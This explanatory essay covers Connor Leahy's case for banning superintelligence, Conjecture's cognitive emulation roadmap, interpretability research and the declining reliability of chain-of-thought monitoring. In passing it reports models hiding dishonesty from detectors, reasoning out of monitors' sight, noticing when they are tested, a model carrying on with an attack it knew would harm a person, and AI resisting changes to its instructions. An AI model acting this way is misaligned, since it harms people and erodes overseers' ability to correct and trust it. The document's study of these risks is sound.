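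Acting on such readings is also harder than obtaining them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code in the same model, hoping to make it less reckless, it became more aggressive. It had apparently been using those features to recognize what it shouldn't do. Training a model until a detector stops finding dishonesty may teach the model to represent dishonesty in a form the detector misses.

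The most optimistic recent work comes from the startup Goodfire, whose researcher Nick Cammarata argued in a widely read essay that neural networks are much tidier than people had assumed. His example was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. According to Cammarata, the neuron detects a V shape that both have, though it had seemed hopelessly mixed up. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, also quotes skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

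In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) supported the hunch with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do, and another model used these to distinguish passages that would make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. If this holds for larger models, researchers may not need to translate a network into features before they study it. They would still have to explain how the neurons together produce a decision, and Hilton's figure suggests how much of that work remains.

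### Reading what a model writes

For most practical monitoring, developers have had an easier option, which is to have people or other AI systems read the reasoning that leading models write out before they answer. This has caught a lot of misbehavior, but it isn't interpretability in Leahy's sense, because the text is another output of the network and may leave out what drove the answer.

Monitoring models' written reasoning is also becoming less dependable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing their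 reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. If so, developers can expect this ability to grow as their base models improve.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's team has also moved away from its long-term project of fully understanding networks. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activity directly. Such monitors would have to take over from written reasoning as it becomes less informative, but the UK institute says no other method can fully replace written reasoning yet.

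## What Leahy thinks a real solution would require

Leahy wants developers to have a reason to trust an AI system before they switch it on. In April 2026, he pointed Canadian senators to nuclear reactor licensing as a model (Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications, *Evidence*, 2026). Before anyone may build a reactor, its designers have to write a detailed case for why the design is safe, and a regulator has to examine that case and issue a licence. Leahy said nobody knows how to write such a case for superintelligence.

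A safety case has to explain causes. A reactor's designers can say what will happen if a pump fails, because they know how the pump affects the temperature of the core. A developer who reports that a model refused 10,000 harmful requests cannot similarly explain why it should refuse the next one. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) illustrate the problem with Oracle's database, whose code, according to a former employee, had become so tangled that programmers ran millions of tests after changing a single line. Leahy and Alfour think AI developers are worse off because, unlike Oracle's programmers, they cannot test each part separately.

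In an online exchange after the roadmap came out, Leahy said that with an unlimited budget and 200 years, he would want a far deeper theory of algorithms and better formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The theory would settle P versus PSPACE, the question of whether every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory can also be solved in a reasonable amount of time. It would also predict how hard a given task is for a given set of tools. At present nobody can say in advance why recognizing a dog is easy for a neural network but very hard to program by hand.

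Leahy doesn't expect to get 200 years, so he proposes what he calls the "bare minimum for Science to work". Developers would build only systems they can take apart and predict. He admits this is "a grubby engineering compromise". He thinks any less demanding plan would depend on luck, such as language models turning out to be nice because of some deep pattern in physics.

### Cognitive emulation

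Conjecture's version of this minimum was cognitive emulation, or CoEm. In February 2023, its *Cognitive Emulation* proposed building AI that reasons the way people do. Such a system would play chess well, for example, because it reasoned about the game like a human player. Conjecture wanted to copy the steps of human thought, not the brain's neurons, so that people could follow the system's work and would find its mistakes familiar. The systems would have roughly human ability and would still need a careful user.

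Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works for reasons nobody understands. CoEm would still contain some, but its developers would use as little as possible and keep track of where it is. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which rules out certain memory errors by default. Programmers who need to switch off that protection must mark that code as "unsafe", so others can see where the risk is.

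The proposal also includes a test of whether any arrangement that relies on people would behave in much the same way if CoEms replaced them. If it would, existing laws and institutions should be able to handle CoEm workers, since they already handle human ones. One commenter found this unconvincing because society doesn't control its human organizations very well, including the companies racing to build AI.

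An invented example shows how the approach differs from a chatbot. An online shop has charged 40 customers twice, and an engineer wants to know why.

The engineer could paste the code and the error logs into a chatbot. It answers that the payment code retries after a timeout without checking whether the first charge went through, and it supplies a corrected version. The diagnosis may well be right, and the engineer can test the new code. But the explanation is just more text from the same network, so the engineer can't tell whether the model worked through the logs or recognized a common bug and guessed.

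A CoEm-style system would split up the job:

1. Ordinary code collects the logs for the 40 double charges and for 40 normal orders.
2. A small language model labels each order's log as showing a timeout, a refused card or something else.
3. Ordinary code counts the labels and finds timeouts in 38 of the double charges but only one of the normal orders.
4. A language model suggests causes that would fit these counts.
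5. Ordinary code tests each suggestion on a copy of the shop. With retries switched off, timeouts no longer lead to double charges.
6. The engineer reads the record and decides what to change in the real shop.

Nobody understands the language models in steps 2 and 4 any better than they understand the chatbot. But the engineer can check the 80 labels by hand, and a bad guess in step 4 will probably fail in step 5. The engineer can also see from the record that two double charges remain unexplained, which a chatbot's confident answer might have left out. However, someone had to design all these steps, and they may be useless for a different kind of fault.

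### The roadmap

By December 2024, Leahy and Alfour had turned the idea into a five-phase plan. They began with a platform called Tactics, for running programs that call language models, and a programming language called CTAC, which they described as an early proof of concept.

After that, they wanted to extend what a system can do by adding readable code without changing the language model. Their inspiration was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them in later ones. People can review such programs before they run, pause them while they run, or study the record afterwards.

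Readable code can still become a mess as it accumulates. Voyager wrote sensible programs for crafting a chest and mining coal, but also one called "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A person could read any one of these programs, but a library of thousands would start to resemble the code of Oracle's database. Leahy and Alfour call this the key problem of the phase. They suggest better debuggers and measures of complexity, but don't claim to have solved it.

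The fourth phase would change how the language model itself learns. Developers would add one piece of knowledge at a time, check how the model had absorbed it and what else had changed, and undo the change if they didn't like the result. Ideally they would start from an "empty" model that had learned patterns but no facts. They could then trace the model's behavior back to the data it received and what it learned from that data. Leahy and Alfour call this cognitive provenance.

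This phase matters most for Leahy's complaint about RLHF. If it worked, a developer could see whether a thumbs-down had taught the model "do not threaten users" or "do not get caught". The roadmap acknowledges that this phase was highly speculative. Conjecture couldn't afford to train an empty model, so it experimented with further training of existing ones. It isn't clear that anyone could separate patterns from facts so neatly, since much of what a model learns about how people reason comes from text about particular people and events.

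By the last phase, full cognitive emulation, the systems would reuse methods that experts now mostly pass on by word of mouth, such as the tricks mathematicians use to find proofs.

### "51% aligned"

Seth Herd, who writes about aligning AI agents built on language models, posted a long reply to the roadmap on the forum LessWrong. He liked the Voyager idea because he thought agents that reason in readable steps were the best route to survival. But he feared that Leahy, and talented people who followed him, would spend years building AI properly while someone else rushed ahead. Herd had also never seen a plan for a pause that dealt with how hard it would be to enforce internationally or what would happen if Russia and China carried on.

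Herd wanted Leahy to work on the AI that companies are likely to build anyway. In May 2024, Herd had argued in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that developers would find it easier to make an AI that does as it is told than one with good values of its own. He now added that such an AI might not need to be nearly perfect, since good people have nasty thoughts and don't act on them. In his view, an agent that reflects on its goals and learns continuously would be under pressure to become coherent, so its better tendencies might win even if it were only "51% aligned".

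Herd didn't give a model of this, but a majority vote is a rough one. Suppose independent impulses vote on each action, and each impulse is good 51% of the time. The majority is then good about 58% of the time with 101 impulses, about 74% with 1,001, and about 98% with 10,001. So a slight lean towards good behavior could be enough.

But this works only if the impulses go wrong independently. If training has taught the agent one bad lesson that affects all of them, they go wrong together, and adding more doesn't help. Leahy's argument about the thumbs-down is about this kind of error. Claude Mythos 5 is also discouraging, since it could recognize that an attack would harm a real person and still carry on with it.

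Leahy made neither point in his reply. He said that cognitive emulation was a plan for keeping AI below superintelligence, so Herd was wrong to see it as an attempt to build a perfect AI. He also argued that one should start from the goal of a safe system and look for a plan that would produce it, rather than start from whatever companies are going to build. He agreed that the world was in a bad position and didn't expect humanity to survive.

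This clears up what Leahy was trying to do but doesn't answer Herd's main question. Herd had asked how likely his approach would have to be to work before it beat the slim chance of a long enough pause. Leahy gave no odds for either. He treated more optimistic plans as dependent on luck, without saying why the push towards coherence would fail. On enforcement, he said he had inside information and experience that wouldn't fit in a comment, so readers can't assess them.

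Herd has since become less confident. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he points out that an AI whose main goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. He suggests giving it a ranked list of goals: shut down when told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then do the task. He admits this feels like a clumsy hack. He still thinks following instructions may be the best realistic bet, although he says people shouldn't be building such powerful AI yet.

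### What Conjecture produced and how it ended

Other critics doubted that Conjecture could carry out its program. Commenters on the 2023 proposal complained that it listed attractive properties without explaining how to achieve them. Conjecture had withheld most technical details because it didn't want to help companies racing to build more powerful AI. That is a reasonable policy, but it made the proposal very hard to evaluate.

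Commenters also asked why anyone would choose such a system over an ordinary one. Conjecture conceded that its path was slower and compared it to Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed a lot of specialized human work and was much weaker than the later, self-taught AlphaZero. One commenter thought the project should have started seven years earlier. Another argued that a small company does more good by making parts that others can use, because cognitive emulation would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

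The last criticism has held up well. Conjecture's early work on sparse autoencoders contributed to a method that much of the field later used. By the time of the roadmap, its cognitive emulation work had produced a platform, an unfinished programming language and some internal debugging tools. Another Conjecture project, an incubator for new researchers called Refine, seemed to have missed its goals, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023).

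According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy said in 2026 that Conjecture had ended after a product pivot. Earlier, in the discussion of the roadmap, he had said he couldn't afford the computers or research team he would need to train models from scratch.

The company's failure fits the worry that a slower, more careful method can't survive in a market full of faster ones, but it doesn't show that cognitive emulation is impossible, since companies fail for many reasons. Another commenter on the roadmap had raised this worry, noting that developers often give up readability to gain ability. Leahy replied that this was ultimately a problem for governments, because building AI that nobody can read is a political choice.

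### Why he wants a ban

Leahy turns from engineering to law because cognitive emulation might let careful people build AI safely, but it can't stop careless people from building something else. He wrote to Herd that if nothing stops them, everyone dies, and no amount of technical alignment research changes that. The roadmap itself assumes that nobody tries to build superintelligence directly.

Leahy and his coauthors describe the danger in *The Compendium* (2024), where they argue, among other things, that AI companies turn people's wish to make AI safe into faster AI development. Leahy points to *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for regulating superintelligence, as the remedy. Conjecture had published a more drastic plan in October 2023, in which a single multinational institution would develop advanced AI and its member states would enforce a moratorium on development by anyone else.

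In December 2025, Leahy took the case to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2025). He reminded members that in 1987, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear arms treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He asked Canada to recognize superintelligence as an extinction risk, begin negotiating an international ban and prevent anyone from building it in Canada.

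Leahy doesn't want to ban AI in general. He and Alfour, who testified with him, said they enjoyed many of today's AI products. Leahy later told the Senate committee that he opposed slowing the construction of data centers, because he thought this would mainly shift power away from the West.

Leahy and Alfour argued that the ban has to come before anyone builds a superintelligence, because people might not recognize the first one until it was too late. It would also be a computer file, which could spread and might be impossible to delete. They therefore want an agreement to cover the steps toward superintelligence, especially AI that improves AI without human oversight.

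### Can anyone enforce it?

Senator Duncan Wilson told Leahy that it was already too late to contain the technology. If some countries stopped the work, he said, companies would take it to others, "like squeezing Jell-O". Leahy answered that countries should ban superintelligence at home, check on one another and sanction any that refuse. If those measures failed, he would treat an attempt to build superintelligence like a threat from weapons of mass destruction and reserve the right to self-defense. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who testified beside him, agreed that governments had to coordinate but said she didn't see all of them doing so.

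Leahy thinks countries have less reason to cheat on the agreement than people assume. In the August 2026 interview that Ashby summarizes, he said superintelligence is an adversary rather than a weapon, so it would destroy any nation that built it. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from cheating.

Governments may not believe it, though, and even a small doubt can be enough to make building a superintelligence seem worthwhile. Suppose a government rates the present situation at 0, controlling a superintelligence at +1, living under a rival's at −5, and losing control to the AI at −10. If nobody else is building one, the government should build only if it thinks its chance of keeping control is above 10/11, or about 91%. Now suppose the government is certain that a rival will build one if it doesn't, and that the rival would have the same chance of keeping control. Building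 first is then better as long as that chance is above zero, because the risk of losing control to the AI is the same either way and the government prefers +1 to −5.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Leahy's proposal needs checks as much as a ban. A government that trusts the checks can act as if nobody else is building superintelligence. As he and Alfour acknowledged, checking is easier for nuclear weapons, because uranium ore is bulky and the centrifuges that enrich it are hard to build. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but copied software isn't. Alfour and Leahy also told the House committee that superintelligence becomes easier to build over time, so the rules would have to cover more and more. An agreement that inspectors could enforce today might be unenforceable in ten years if the necessary hardware became small enough to hide.

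### Narrower slowdowns

Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, described a much more limited plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation he proposed would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

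A country could adopt much of Amodei's plan without waiting for Russia or China to agree, and a delay of a few months would be a much smaller sacrifice than a ban. But the plan probably wouldn't meet Leahy's standard. A nuclear regulator refuses permission until the designers have shown that a reactor is safe, whereas under Amodei's plan the government would step in when a training run looked risky. The plan therefore relies heavily on tests, and the newest models often pick up signs that they are being tested. It could prevent a catastrophe if the main danger is a flaw that evaluators can find within 90 days, but the extra time won't help much if current methods can't find the flaw.

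Paul Christiano favors a different limit. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal them, and competition would then keep the companies from slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. A ban on superintelligence would also need this kind of security, since a thief could take an almost finished system from a country that was complying with the ban.

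Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. He is now much closer to Leahy on the state of the science than his 2023 essay might suggest. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a way while rapidly improving one another, but by Leahy's standard that plan still depends on luck.
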